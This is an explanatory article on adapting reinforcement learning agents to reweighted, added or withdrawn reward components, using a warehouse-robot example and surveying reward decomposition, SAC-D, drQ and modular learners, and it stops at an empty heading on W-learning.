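# Changing a Learning Agent's Task Without Restarting It: Compositional Rewards and General Value Functions

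## What does it mean to change a task without restarting the learner?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program, called an agent, receives a number called a reward after each decision and learns to make the total reward as large as possible. Researchers have trained agents this way to play games, control robots and drive cars.

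The reward represents what an agent's designers want, which can change. For example, a delivery company may start to worry about its electricity bill, or a city may find that its traffic lights increase exhaust fumes near a school. An agent that spent months learning the old reward then has to learn again, often from scratch, even though its environment is the same. Several families of methods try to avoid this by keeping the parts of a task separate, so that designers can change one part while the agent keeps most of what it learned.

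### A robot at two junctions

In a small example, a robot delivers parcels in a warehouse. Each run starts at junction 1, where the robot can go *short* and finish the run, or go *long* and reach junction 2. There it can drive in *careful* mode, which uses less energy but scrapes the floor, or in *fast* mode. Parcels delivered, energy used and floor damage are the *reward components* of a run, with the last two recorded as negative numbers. The designers combine them into one reward using *weights*, which set how much each component counts. At first the weights are (1, 1, 0), so each parcel adds one point, each unit of energy subtracts one, and floor damage has no effect.

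| Plan | Parcels | Energy | Floor damage | Total with weights (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 7 | −4 | 0 | 3 |
| Long, then careful | 6 | −1 | −4 | 5 |
| Long, then fast | 9 | −5 | 0 | 4 |

The best plan is long, then careful, worth 5.

The junctions are the *states*, and short, long, careful and fast are the *actions*. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. In Murphy's (2024) *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards from its starting state. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment onward. Most work shrinks later rewards by a *discount* γ between 0 and 1, which makes the return R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps later counts for about a third as much. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) lets the discount vary from one move to the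 next, so the end of a run is a move with a discount of zero. The robot's runs are short enough to use a discount of 1, so its return is the plain sum of its rewards.

A *value function* gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Under the robot's best policy, Q at junction 2 is 5 for careful and 4 for fast. At junction 1 it is 3 for short and 5 for long, where the 5 assumes the robot takes careful next. The robot can act optimally using only these four numbers, by taking the action with the higher value at each junction.

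It has to estimate them from experience, though, and a learning agent sometimes tries actions that it does not rate highest. Suppose the robot, while exploring, drives careful on half of its visits to junction 2 and fast on the other half. An *on-policy* method such as SARSA estimates the value of the behaviour that the agent follows, so its estimate for long settles around 4.5. *Off-policy* methods estimate the value of one policy from experience with another. Q-learning, the best-known of them, calculates values as if the highest-rated action will always follow, so its estimate for long settles at 5, provided the robot tries both modes often enough. Off-policy learning is important when tasks change, because the agent can use experience gathered in pursuit of one goal to learn about another.

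### Why one stored number is no help

Suppose the weight on energy is halved, so that the weights become (1, 0.5, 0). Fast is now worth 6.5 and careful only 5.5, so the robot should switch to fast. It cannot work this out from its four stored numbers. The 5 for careful could stand for six parcels and one unit of energy, or for nine parcels and four units, which would be worth 5.5 and 7 under the new weights. The learner cannot recover the parts from their sum alone. Some changes are harmless, such as doubling both weights, which doubles every value and so keeps their order and the best plan the same.

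*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) explains that learned policies and Q-values may no longer be optimal after the reward changes, and that standard Q-learning then performs poorly. Q-learning can recover with fresh experience, but each stored value has to move gradually from the old total to the new one.

Standard techniques require the reward weights to be set before training begins, as *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes. In practice, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), engineers assign rewards and penalties to events, train an agent, look at what it does, and adjust the numbers until the behaviour is acceptable. They may never see a much better compromise that different numbers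 would have produced. The effect of a weight is also hard to predict; for example, doubling the reward for electricity output does not necessarily double the output.

A single total also makes mistakes hard to diagnose. Hayes and colleagues imagine a household robot that has smashed a vase. If the owner asks why it did not swerve, a robot with a single value can only report that swerving would have lowered the total by 3.451. A robot with separate values could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of running into the family dog by 0.5%. The owner can then judge whether the robot overestimated the risk to the dog or gave that risk too much weight, two faults that need different repairs.

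### Reweight, add, withdraw

White separates the environment (the states, the actions and the probabilities of moving between states) from the task that designers define in it, which includes the reward and the discount. In the same office, one agent may have to reach the kitchen and another the conference room. The changes discussed here alter the reward and leave the environment as it is.

*Reweighting* changes how much an existing component counts. *Adding* brings in a component the agent has never measured, and *withdrawing* permanently sets a component's weight to zero. In the warehouse, any of these can change which plan is best.

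| Change | New weights | Short | Long, careful | Long, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1, 0) | 3 | **5** | 4 |
| Reweight: energy costs half as much | (1, 0.5, 0) | 5 | 5.5 | **6.5** |
| Add: floor damage starts to count | (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | **4** |
| Withdraw: energy no longer counts | (1, 0, 0) | 7 | 6 | **9** |

Whether the floor-damage row is an addition depends on the robot's history. If the robot has recorded scratches all along at a weight of zero, raising the weight to 1 is only a reweighting, and the robot already has the data it needs. If it never had a sensor for scratches, it has no estimate of damage for any action. Hayes and colleagues give a realistic example in which a traffic controller treats pollution as one objective until someone looks at a map of the results and sees high levels around a school. The designers then split the objective in two, one for the city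 and one for sensitive places, and the agent has never observed the second separately.

Withdrawing a component is arithmetically the same as setting its weight to zero, but withdrawal is meant to be permanent. The designers may stop measuring the component altogether, and bringing it back later would then amount to adding it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) use "removed" in a different sense in *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal*, which studies agents whose objectives come and go during training. There, a removed objective still has to be met, and only its reward signal has disappeared, as when the sensor behind "stay in the middle lane" breaks while some passengers still want the middle lane. Their agent has to remember the objective, whereas designers who withdraw energy from a warehouse robot's reward want the robot to stop taking energy into account.

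### How much learning still counts as no restart?

Adaptation without retraining from scratch can mean different things. In the strictest version, the agent does *no further learning* and acts on the new task at once, using what it has. Hayes and colleagues recommend this for users whose preferences shift over time. The agent learns a suitable set of policies beforehand and switches between them, which avoids the period of poor behaviour that a single policy would go through while adapting to each shift. For the robot, preparation means storing all three rows of the first table, after which a reweighting takes a few multiplications.

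*Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) describes a system that also adds and drops objectives without new training. In its main example, a robot feeds cats in a shelter, and requests for food appear and vanish as the cats wander. Each request gets its own policy. At regular intervals the policies bid for control, and the highest bidder chooses the robot's actions until the next auction. A penalty on bids discourages exaggeration. When a cat leaves, the system deletes its policy, and when another cat gets hungry, the system starts a new copy of the already trained policy. In a gridworld version of the shelter and in two Atari games, this did much better than a single policy trained on all the objectives together. But all the objectives have to come from one family. A different kind of objective, such as protecting the floor, would first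 need its own policy.

*Brief further learning* is a looser standard. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) studies robots whose reward or physics changes abruptly after initial training. The hope is that the old network parameters are a good starting point for learning new ones quickly. Li and colleagues found a case of this with a simulated four-legged robot. Their network has a shared body and a separate output for each objective, and it adds an output when a new objective arrives. The robot had already learned to move in one direction when it was given a task that combined this with a direction it had not practised. At the start of that task, its range of trade-offs between the two was already better than what a newly initialised network reached by the end. Li and colleagues credit transferable skills such as sensible control of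 the joints. The earlier training would presumably have helped less with an objective less related to walking.

The remaining possibility is *relearning from stored experience*, in which the agent learns again from its records, some of which are out of date. *Adaptive Memory for Online Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Model Changes* (Maity, Modak and Toso, 2026) studies a sequence of deployments between which a small fraction of the rewards and transition probabilities may change, without the agent being told which. Discarding all the old data would waste the part that is still accurate, while pooling all of it would bias the estimates of whatever had changed, so the algorithm decides which data to use separately for each state and action. To estimate a reward, it starts with the newest deployment and adds earlier ones, most recent first, as long as a single average reward is statistically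 compatible with all the data so far. It estimates transition probabilities in the same way. If the reward changed for only one corridor, the robot would discard its old reward data for that corridor and keep its records of all the others.

*Knowledge Retention in Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent whose tasks differ only in their rewards. Instead of keeping an archive, the agent rehearses synthetic experience from a generative model so that it does not forget how the environment works.

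### Measuring success

Suppose floor damage starts to count at weight 1 and the robot carries on as before. Its next run scores 1, so its *performance just after the change* is 1. The best plan, long and fast, would have scored 4. Say the robot takes ten runs to notice the change, spends five more on the short route, which scores 3, and then settles on the best plan. Its *regret while adapting*, meaning the total it lost against the best plan, is 10 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 35. Its final *distance from the new optimum* is 0.

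These measures can rank agents differently. A second robot that switches to the short route at once and stays there scores 3 on its first run, much better than 1, but it loses one point on every run forever. Its total loss is smaller than that of the robot that kept learning up to the 35th run, and larger after that. An agent can therefore reuse old knowledge quickly but never find the best behaviour for the new task.

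Maity and colleagues measure the average gap between the agent's expected return and the best possible one over all deployments, including the agent's policy before it makes any new observations. They prove that in the long run this gap is at most on the order of √(ε/H), up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the largest fraction of entries that can change between deployments and H is the number of observations in each. The result holds when ε is small relative to the number of states, and remembering about 1/ε past deployments is enough. The proof assumes that the agent knows when each deployment begins and receives independent samples that can cover every state and action. A robot driving along corridors does not receive such samples.

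For an agent that prepares a set of policies, Hayes and colleagues describe a worst-case measure called the *maximal utility loss*. It is the largest gap in utility, across all admissible preferences, between the best possible policy and the best policy in the set. If the robot had stored only the short plan and the careful one, it would lose 1 point when floor damage was added to the task and 2 points when energy was removed. If those were the only changes allowed, the maximal utility loss would be 2.

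Averages over a long sequence of tasks need more caution. Deschamps, Chaput and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Based Soft Masking for Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a series of changing preferences, a problem they call almost entirely unstudied. They measured *forward transfer*, the average score on preferences still to come, and *backward transfer*, the change in score on earlier ones. In one environment, a tree with fruit at the ends of its branches, every agent got stuck on a solution to the first preference and hardly changed after that. Backward transfer was about zero, which looks as if the agents forgot nothing. Forward transfer was positive, but it averages scores between 0 and 1, so it cannot be negative, and an agent that learns nothing new can still get a respectable figure.

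Even an accurately measured total return can hide how an agent earned it, for instance by neglecting one objective or running a small risk of disaster. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) raises this objection in a review of the field. Among the methods it covers, it found no evaluation of a single agent that keeps running and revises its trade-offs between objectives, between sooner and later rewards, and between risks as priorities change.

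### Hayes and colleagues on adding an objective

Adding a component is the hardest of the three changes for an agent, because it starts with no estimates for the new component. Hayes and colleagues list this among the open problems of their field. They say an agent should ideally take in new or modified objectives without discarding what it has learned, and with minimal regret while it adjusts its policy. They suggest two ways to do this.

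One way is to keep an archive of the agent's experience under its current policy. When the specification changes, the agent learns offline from the archive, with no further contact with the environment. How well this works depends on what the archive holds. In the warehouse, the robot can't estimate floor damage from a log of parcels and energy, but it might be able to from camera footage of the floor. If the robot has always followed what was its best plan, the footage will show that long and careful is now worth only 1, but it will include no runs in fast mode, the plan the robot now needs.

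The other approach is for the agent to prepare before its task changes. During its original training, it identifies states that could matter to a future objective, for example because they look very different from the rest, and creates rewards for reaching them. If a user later defines an objective around those states, the agent can update its policy rapidly. General value functions, which predict the future total of any chosen signal, allow similar preparation. The robot would have to guess well which states will matter, though, and if it has only tracked parcels and its battery level, it may not distinguish a scratched floor from a clean one.

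## Why keep a separate value estimate for each part of the reward?

The warehouse robot could not respond when energy became cheaper because it had stored only totals. Suppose it instead stores separate numbers for the parcels, energy and floor damage it expects from the rest of the run after each action. It collects nothing on the way to junction 2, so under its original plan (long, then careful) the numbers are as follows.

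| Action | Parcels | Energy | Floor damage | Total with weights (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction 1: short | 7 | −4 | 0 | 3 |
| Junction 1: long | 6 | −1 | −4 | 5 |
| Junction 2: careful | 6 | −1 | −4 | 5 |
| Junction 2: fast | 9 | −5 | 0 | 4 |

When the designers change the weights, the robot can recalculate all four totals without driving anywhere. Researchers call this approach *value decomposition* or *reward decomposition*.

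### The value of a sum is the sum of the values

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give a short proof that the recalculated totals are correct. Suppose the reward at every step is a weighted sum of m components:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₘRₘ

The return is a discounted sum of these rewards, and the order of addition makes no difference, so it also equals w₁ times the return from the first component, plus w₂ times the return from the second, and so on. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the components depend on one another, so the same holds for expected returns. For a fixed policy, then,

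Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + … + wₘQₘ(s, a)

where Qᵢ is the expected return from component i alone. Every Qᵢ has to describe the same policy with the same discount, and the weights have to stay constant during a run. The components themselves can be complicated, for example a penalty that grows with the square of the robot's speed.

The identity fails for *optimal* values. The robot can deliver at most 9 parcels, by going long and fast, and can use as little as 1 unit of energy, by going long and careful. Adding these values gives 9 − 1 = 8, but no plan scores more than 5 with the original weights. The 9 and the −1 assume different choices at junction 2, and the robot can make only one of them. If no weight is negative, the weighted sum of the best component values is at least the best total, and it is higher unless a single policy is best for every component with a positive weight.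 Methods that give each component a separate learner with its own policy therefore tend to overestimate the best total.

### Withdrawing energy from the robot's task

Suppose the designers stop caring about energy, so the weights become (1, 0, 0). At junction 1, the robot's stored values give 7 for short and 6 for long. It takes the short route and earns 7, whereas its old plan would have earned 6. In general, if an agent knows the exact values of its old policy, choosing the highest-valued action in every state never does worse than that policy.

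But the best plan, long and fast, earns 9. The robot misses it because the stored 6 for long is based on driving carefully afterwards, whereas the robot would now drive fast at junction 2, where fast is worth 9 and careful only 6. To find the best plan, it must evaluate its new policy, which is short at junction 1 and fast at junction 2. Under this policy, the components for long are 9, −5 and 0, so long is worth 9. When the robot chooses again, it takes the long route. Textbooks call this alternation of evaluation and improvement *policy iteration*.

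How far the first round gets depends on the change. The middle row below assumes that the robot has estimated floor damage all along.

| New weights | Short | Long, then careful | First new plan | Earns | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5, 0) | 5 | 5.5 | Long, then fast | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1 | Short | 3 | 4 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 7 | 6 | Short | 7 | 9 |

When the penalty for using energy falls, the robot still takes the long route and finds the best plan immediately. In the other two cases, it settles for the short route until it re-evaluates the long one.

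A robot that always goes short never reaches junction 2, though, so it gets no new experience of what follows a long move. If it learns only from what it currently does, it can stay at 7 forever. It has to explore now and then, or learn off-policy from old records. Here the robot already has the right components for fast, so replaying the record of an old trip from junction 1 to junction 2 corrects the value of long without any new driving.

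*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) studies an off-policy update of this kind, called drQ. After each move, the agent finds the action with the highest *total* value in the next state. It then shifts every component's estimate towards that component's reward plus the discounted estimate for that same action. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that when the agent keeps its values in a table, each estimate converges to the component's value under the optimal policy for the total reward. The proof requires learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace and infinitely many updates of every action in every state. A robot that neither visits junction 2 nor replays past visits to it does not meet the second condition.

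An on-policy method has a different fault: its components describe the robot as it explores, so they do not describe the robot that follows its best plan after training. If the robot explores both modes equally, the value of 4.5 for long would split into components of 7.5, −3 and −2.

Reweighting also depends on accurate estimates for actions that the old policy avoided. A neural network trained mostly on careful driving may misjudge how much energy fast driving uses, and raising the weight on energy would magnify that error.

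Even perfect estimates describe only the current policy. MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limits of their method. Changing the weights does not show what to expect after the agent has optimised its policy for them. A designer who sets the energy weight to zero sees values of 7 and 6 at junction 1, and has to let the robot relearn to see the 9.

### SAC-D, step by step

The robot can directly compare its two actions at each junction, but a robot arm that can apply any amount of torque has infinitely many actions, too many to compare one by one. *Actor-critic* methods handle this by training two kinds of network. A *critic* estimates action values, and an *actor*, which is the policy, gradually shifts towards actions with higher estimated values. *Soft actor-critic* (SAC) is a popular off-policy version that also rewards the policy for staying somewhat random, so that it does not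 settle on one behaviour too early. MacGlashan and colleagues adapted SAC to value decomposition as SAC-D.

The critic has one output for each reward component, plus one for the randomness bonus, and the outputs share the network's hidden layers. Each output learns by SAC's usual rule, but from its own component of the reward. Because every output evaluates the same policy, their weighted sum estimates the value of the full reward, and the actor can train on that sum. The weights appear only in the sum, so designers can change them without changing what the critic has to predict about the current policy. However, the actor is a separate network and has to train further before it acts on the new weights.

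This alone did not match SAC, so MacGlashan and colleagues made two corrections. One concerns SAC's pair of critics. Actors tend to exploit actions that a critic overrates, so SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. SAC-D finds the critic with the lower total and uses all of its component predictions. Suppose one critic predicts 6 for parcels and −3 for energy, and the other predicts 8 and −4. Their totals are 3 and 4, so SAC-D uses 6 and −3. Taking the lower estimate for each component separately would give 6 and −4, which add up to 2, less than either critic's total.

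The second correction deals with the shared layers, where a change that improves energy predictions may worsen parcel predictions, and a component with very large errors can outweigh the others. *Conflict-averse gradient descent* (CAGrad), a method from multi-task learning, replaces the plain average of the components' gradients with a weighted combination chosen to maximize the improvement of the component that improves least. In SAC-D, it tended to give less weight to the components with the largest errors.

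MacGlashan and colleagues compared the variants with SAC on eight simulated control tasks, including landing a spacecraft and walking on two or four legs. The rewards in these tasks were already sums of several terms, so the researchers only had to make each term available separately. They used SAC's published settings without tuning them for SAC-D. Over all eight tasks, SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC, but its scores varied more between runs. The naive version scored significantly lower than SAC.

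With CAGrad, SAC-D clearly beat SAC at making a two-legged robot cross obstacles, though MacGlashan and colleagues make no strong claims about when to expect such gains. Without CAGrad, SAC-D did much worse than SAC on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. Ant runs rarely end early, but when one does, all future progress, survival bonuses and control penalties stop at once. SAC-D's critic had few examples of this and made enormous errors on them. SAC may have been less affected because rewards and penalties partly cancel in a single total. When MacGlashan and colleagues removed early endings from Ant, the gap between SAC-D and SAC shrank considerably.

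Decomposition therefore did little harm to final performance, but it slowed training. On the obstacle course, SAC made 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad only 26, because CAGrad solves a small optimisation problem at every step. A faster solver might narrow the difference.

### Which components affect a decision?

A component can have a large value and still make no difference to what an agent does. If the robot will deliver seven parcels whichever way it turns, parcels play no part in the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore introduced a measure of *influence*. Ideally it would be the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the best policy without component i. That would require training a new policy for every component, so they compare the directions in which a single improvement step would move the current action:

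influence of component i = λ × ‖∇Q − ∇Q₋ᵢ‖

Here λ is the step size, Q₋ᵢ is the total value without component i, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action. The two totals differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the influence depends on how steeply the component's weighted value changes around the current action. Dividing each component's influence by the sum of all the influences gives its share. Because the measure covers only one step, a component with little influence now could still change the best plan if designers removed it and retrained the agent.

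In one run of the obstacle course, the reward for moving forward dominated the penalty for falling until the robot got stuck, except when it was about to fall into a pit. Once the robot was stuck, the penalty dominated because standing still was better than falling. On average, the penalty was dominant early in training and became less dominant as the robot improved. An untrained robot falls far more often than it walks, so it learns about falling first and may learn to stand still.

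MacGlashan and colleagues responded by gradually raising the penalty's weight from 0.01 to nearly 1 over about a million training steps. In ten trials, robots trained this way made significantly more forward progress during the first 200,000 steps than robots with a constant weight of 1. The critic learned to predict falls from the beginning, so the experiment changed the weight of an existing part of the reward rather than adding a new one.

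### Does decomposition make learning easier?

Separate values helped little on their own in experiments by Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), reported in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*. They gave PPO, a standard on-policy algorithm, one value output per reward term and tested it on 13 standard simulated robot tasks and two custom tasks with many extra objectives. Scores improved by 0.21% on average, with a gain of 2.1% on the standard tasks and a loss of 12% on the custom ones. The average gain rose to 9.5% when they also used the separate values to resolve conflicts in the policy update, by removing the part of a penalty's gradient, such as a torque penalty's, that opposed the main task. Much of that average comes from one task, humanoid running, which improved by almost 80%; on the 13 standard tasks the gain was 4.6%. The method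 also weakens penalties whenever they conflict with the task, so the weights no longer fully determine the trade-off, which is a drawback for designers who want to control behaviour by reweighting.

Saxena, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *VADAR*, found larger benefits on long kitchen tasks such as loading a dishwasher. They split each task into subgoals, trained the critic to predict success at each one, and trained one policy on a weighted sum of the predictions, with weights that depend on which subgoals the robot has already reached. A version that added up the subgoal rewards before learning failed to learn the harder kitchen tasks and learned more slowly elsewhere. The identity implies that adding up the rewards before learning is equivalent to adding up the values afterwards if the weights are fixed and the values are exact. It does not strictly cover this comparison, because the weights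 vary and the critic's estimates are approximate.

To find out whether the critic itself had improved, Saxena and colleagues froze a policy that imitated demonstrations and let a critic choose the best of four actions the policy proposed. On a tool-hanging task, the policy succeeded 32% of the time without a critic, 44% with an ordinary critic trained only on final success, and 77% with the subgoal critic. The benefit was small on another task, soaking a pan. They hypothesize that nearby subgoals teach the shared layers useful features long before the final reward becomes predictable. The ordinary critic never received the subgoal information, so this comparison measures the combined benefit of richer feedback and separate values.

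Their test with a safety objective is closer to a change of priorities. The agent had to push a block into place without hitting an obstacle, with the safety penalty weighted at 0.1, 1, 5 or 10. With a single critic for the combined reward, success fell to nearly zero at 5 and above. With separate critics, it fell only moderately at 5, and the agent still made some progress at 10. Saxena and colleagues suspect that separate critics are easier to train because their targets do not contain the safety weight. They trained a new agent for each weight, though, so the test measured how sensitive learning is to a weight chosen in advance, not how fast an agent adapts when the weight changes.

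The right weights also depend on the units of each component. If designers switch from measuring energy in kilojoules to joules, the energy component becomes a thousand times larger and dominates the others unless they reduce its weight. In *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2021) also train a separate value function for each objective under one shared policy. They use each value function to compute an improved policy for its objective, rather than adding up the values, and then train the shared policy to imitate all the improved policies. The weights set how closely it follows each one. Under suitable conditions, the units then have no effect on the trade-off between objectives.

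### Explaining and debugging decisions

Juozapaitis and colleagues developed drQ to explain agents' choices, which requires component values that match what the agent will do. Their *reward difference explanation* subtracts one action's component values from another's. At junction 2, under the original weights, careful driving scores 3 points lower than fast driving on parcels but 4 points higher on energy, so the robot drives carefully.

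With ten components such a list gets long, so they also define a *minimal sufficient explanation*. It contains the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, and the smallest set of disadvantages needed to show that all of those advantages are necessary. In the robot's case, the explanation consists of energy and parcels.

The results most useful to developers have been the unexpected ones. Juozapaitis and colleagues studied agents that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft and found that the rewards for landing safely and not crashing hardly affected the agents' decisions. Almost all the influence came from *shaping rewards*, which are extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, such as a bonus for approaching the landing pad. MacGlashan and colleagues later found that shaping rewards had a large influence in the same task. A designer who didn't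 know this might reweight the landing reward and be puzzled by how little changed.

Juozapaitis and colleagues also noticed positive predicted values for components that could only be penalties. They traced the error to Adam, the algorithm that adjusted the network's parameters, which could produce small positive values early in training that later updates amplified. The wrong sign would have been very hard to spot in a single total. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a milder version of this error in their crash predictions and prevented it by capping them at zero. The cap made the predictions easier to read but did not change how well the agent learned.

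A third fault was in the agent's observations. MacGlashan and colleagues found that predictions of the landing reward stayed constant after touchdown, even though the reward was getting closer. The simulator waits before it gives the reward, and the agent's observations did not change during the wait. Changing the weight on landing would not have fixed this, but when they added an input for the time since the spacecraft stopped moving, the typical prediction error fell from 5.61 to 1.05.

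It is less clear whether such explanations help people who are not developers. A difference in component values identifies the reward behind a choice, but not which parts of the agent's input affected it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining reinforcement learning to mere mortals*, showed 124 non-experts an agent playing a simple strategy game. Participants saw bars for the component values, *saliency maps* (which highlight the parts of the screen that affect the agent's output), both, or neither. Only the group with both understood the agent significantly better than the group with neither. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) combined component values with selected clips of an agent's behaviour, and found the component values more useful than the clips for identifying the agent's priorities. According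 to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), several other works pair reward decomposition with a second kind of explanation.

All these methods need an agent that learned its components separately. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead decomposes the reward after training. A language model rewrites the reward function's code so that it returns each component, and a simulator then runs the trained policy forward to predict when each component will arrive. Another language model explains the results in words. In a test on a controller that keeps the water in two tanks at set levels, the explanation was that the controller first corrected the level in one tank and then worked on both. The method needs an accurate simulator but no retraining, so it could also estimate how much reward an existing policy would get from a component that nobody measured during training,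 provided the simulator models that component.

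## What if each objective has its own learner?

In SAC-D and drQ, each reward component has its own value estimate, but a single policy selects every action. A more modular design trains a complete learner for each objective and uses a separate rule, the *arbitrator*, to choose actions. This appeals to designers whose tasks change, because they could add or remove an objective by adding or removing its learner.

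*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes a simple arbitrator. Each learner has its own reward function and reports a value for every available action. The arbitrator adds up these values and takes the action with the highest sum. This works better than having each learner report only its highest-valued action. Suppose one learner values three routes at 10, 9 and 0, and another values them at 0, 9 and 10. Their highest-valued routes are the first and third, each worth 10 in total, but the middle route is worth 18.

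### Why the sums can be too high

When each learner uses Q-learning on its own reward, it assumes that it will choose every later action. In the warehouse, the parcels learner would assume fast mode and the energy learner would assume careful mode. Their values for the long route would then add up to an impossible total of 9 − 1 = 8.

With the original numbers, the robot would take the long route even without the error, so the error does no harm. But suppose the short route delivered 10 parcels instead of 7, making it worth 6. The robot would still take the long route, expecting 8, and would earn 5.

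Russell and Zimdars found that the learners reach the best overall policy if they use SARSA, which evaluates what the robot actually does next. If the robot drives carefully at junction 2, the parcels learner's value for the long route settles at 6 instead of 9. The learners' values for that route then add up to 5, and the robot correctly takes the short route. SARSA's values include the effects of exploration, so the robot has to explore less and less over time for this to work.

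The overrating can also stop an agent from doing anything. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two goals, each with its own learner. The agent can go to either goal, which ends the run, or wait. Suppose both goals are worth 1 and the discount is 0.9. Each learner values waiting at 0.9, because it assumes the agent will go to that learner's goal on the next step. Waiting therefore gets a sum of 1.8, while going to either goal gets 1. The same is true at every step, so the agent waits forever. Breaking ties at random would not help, because waiting always has the higher sum.

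Laroche and colleagues call such states *attractors*. They also occur in tasks where the agent could eventually reach every goal. Suppose three fruits each lie two steps away in different directions, and the fourth direction is a wall. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two. With a discount γ, the learners' values sum to 3γ² for bumping into the wall and γ + 2γ³ for moving towards a fruit. At γ = 0.9 these are 2.43 and 2.36, so the agent keeps bumping into the wall.

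One remedy is a lower discount. Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors in tasks without randomness if the agent can undo every move, no reward is negative, and the discount is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. For an agent that can move in four directions, the limit is 1/3. At that discount, a reward ten steps further away counts for about one sixty-thousandth as much.

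Their other remedy, *empathic* planning, keeps the discount. Each learner updates its estimate using the action the arbitrator would choose next, as drQ does. These updates add up to the ordinary Q-learning update for the total reward, so the summed values are the optimal ones. The proof requires every learner to observe the full state, which loses much of the benefit of separate learners. Laroche and colleagues tested their methods on Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits, two ghosts and about 10²⁸ possible states. A learner responsible for one fruit needs only two inputs, the agent's position and whether that fruit is still there, so its problem is tiny. But those inputs are not enough to predict the arbitrator's next move, which depends on the other fruits.

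Empathic planning still came close to the best possible score. When each learner planned as if it were in control, with a discount of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came near. Lowering the discount to 0.4 stopped this, and the agent learned slightly faster than with empathic planning. But when Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the low discount made distant fruits undetectable, and empathic planning did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

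### Values that survive a change of task

Accurate evaluation makes it harder to change the task. When a learner plans as if it were in control, its values depend only on its own reward, so they stay valid when designers reweight, add or withdraw other objectives. Tajmajer (2017), in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values*, used this independence in a simulated two-dimensional world. Each objective had its own replaceable deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning, and Tajmajer could change the objectives' priorities after training while preserving the agent's overall performance. Empathic learners' values also depend on the arbitrator's choices, so all of these learners may have to relearn when new weights change those choices.

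If every learner evaluates the same fixed policy, such as moving at random, the values add up correctly and stay valid under any weights. But they predict what would happen if the agent moved at random. Laroche and colleagues point out that an agent using these values to choose its actions would refuse to cross a bridge, since random steps would probably take it over the edge.

The best-known success of modular learning nevertheless relied on random movement. In *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) first tried both kinds of learner on a small task, collecting five fruits in a grid. Their architecture did best when its learners evaluated random movement, and it clearly beat a standard deep Q-network of the same size.

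They then turned to Ms. Pac-Man, at the time one of the hardest Atari games for learning agents. The player eats pellets and fruit in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and each of these objects became an objective. The system learned about 1,800 general value functions, each of which predicted how soon a randomly moving player would reach one place. To value a move with respect to a pellet, the system multiplied the prediction for the pellet's location by the pellet's points. Once the player had eaten the pellet, its value dropped to zero, and when a ghost moved, the system switched to the prediction for the ghost's new location. Objectives could therefore appear or disappear without new learning, as long as the system had already learned the predictions for their locations. Each prediction covered only about a thousand states, few enough to store in a table, whereas the whole game had about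 10⁷⁷.

The architecture scored 25,304 points from the game's usual starting position and 23,770 from random positions in games people played. The human scores were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best published results for learning agents were 6,673 and 2,251.

Much of the system was built by hand, however. Van Seijen and colleagues extracted the objects' positions from the screen, specified what each object was worth, and added a penalty of 1,000 for touching a ghost. The positions alone do not explain the result, because A3C, a leading algorithm of the time, scored only 2,423 when it was given them too. But A3C was not given the division of the game into objects and places. As the predictions improved, the ghost penalties came to outweigh the last few pellets in a level, and the agent had trouble finishing. They fixed this by hand, rescaling the combined value of everything that earned points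 to between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost multiplier to 10, after which the agent no longer maximised a sum with constant weights.

The same work is known for reaching 999,990 points, the most that the game can display. That score came from an extra component that recorded any sequence of moves that completed a level without losing a life, and replayed it when that level came up again. Replaying moves works only because the game always starts the same way.

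### W-learning

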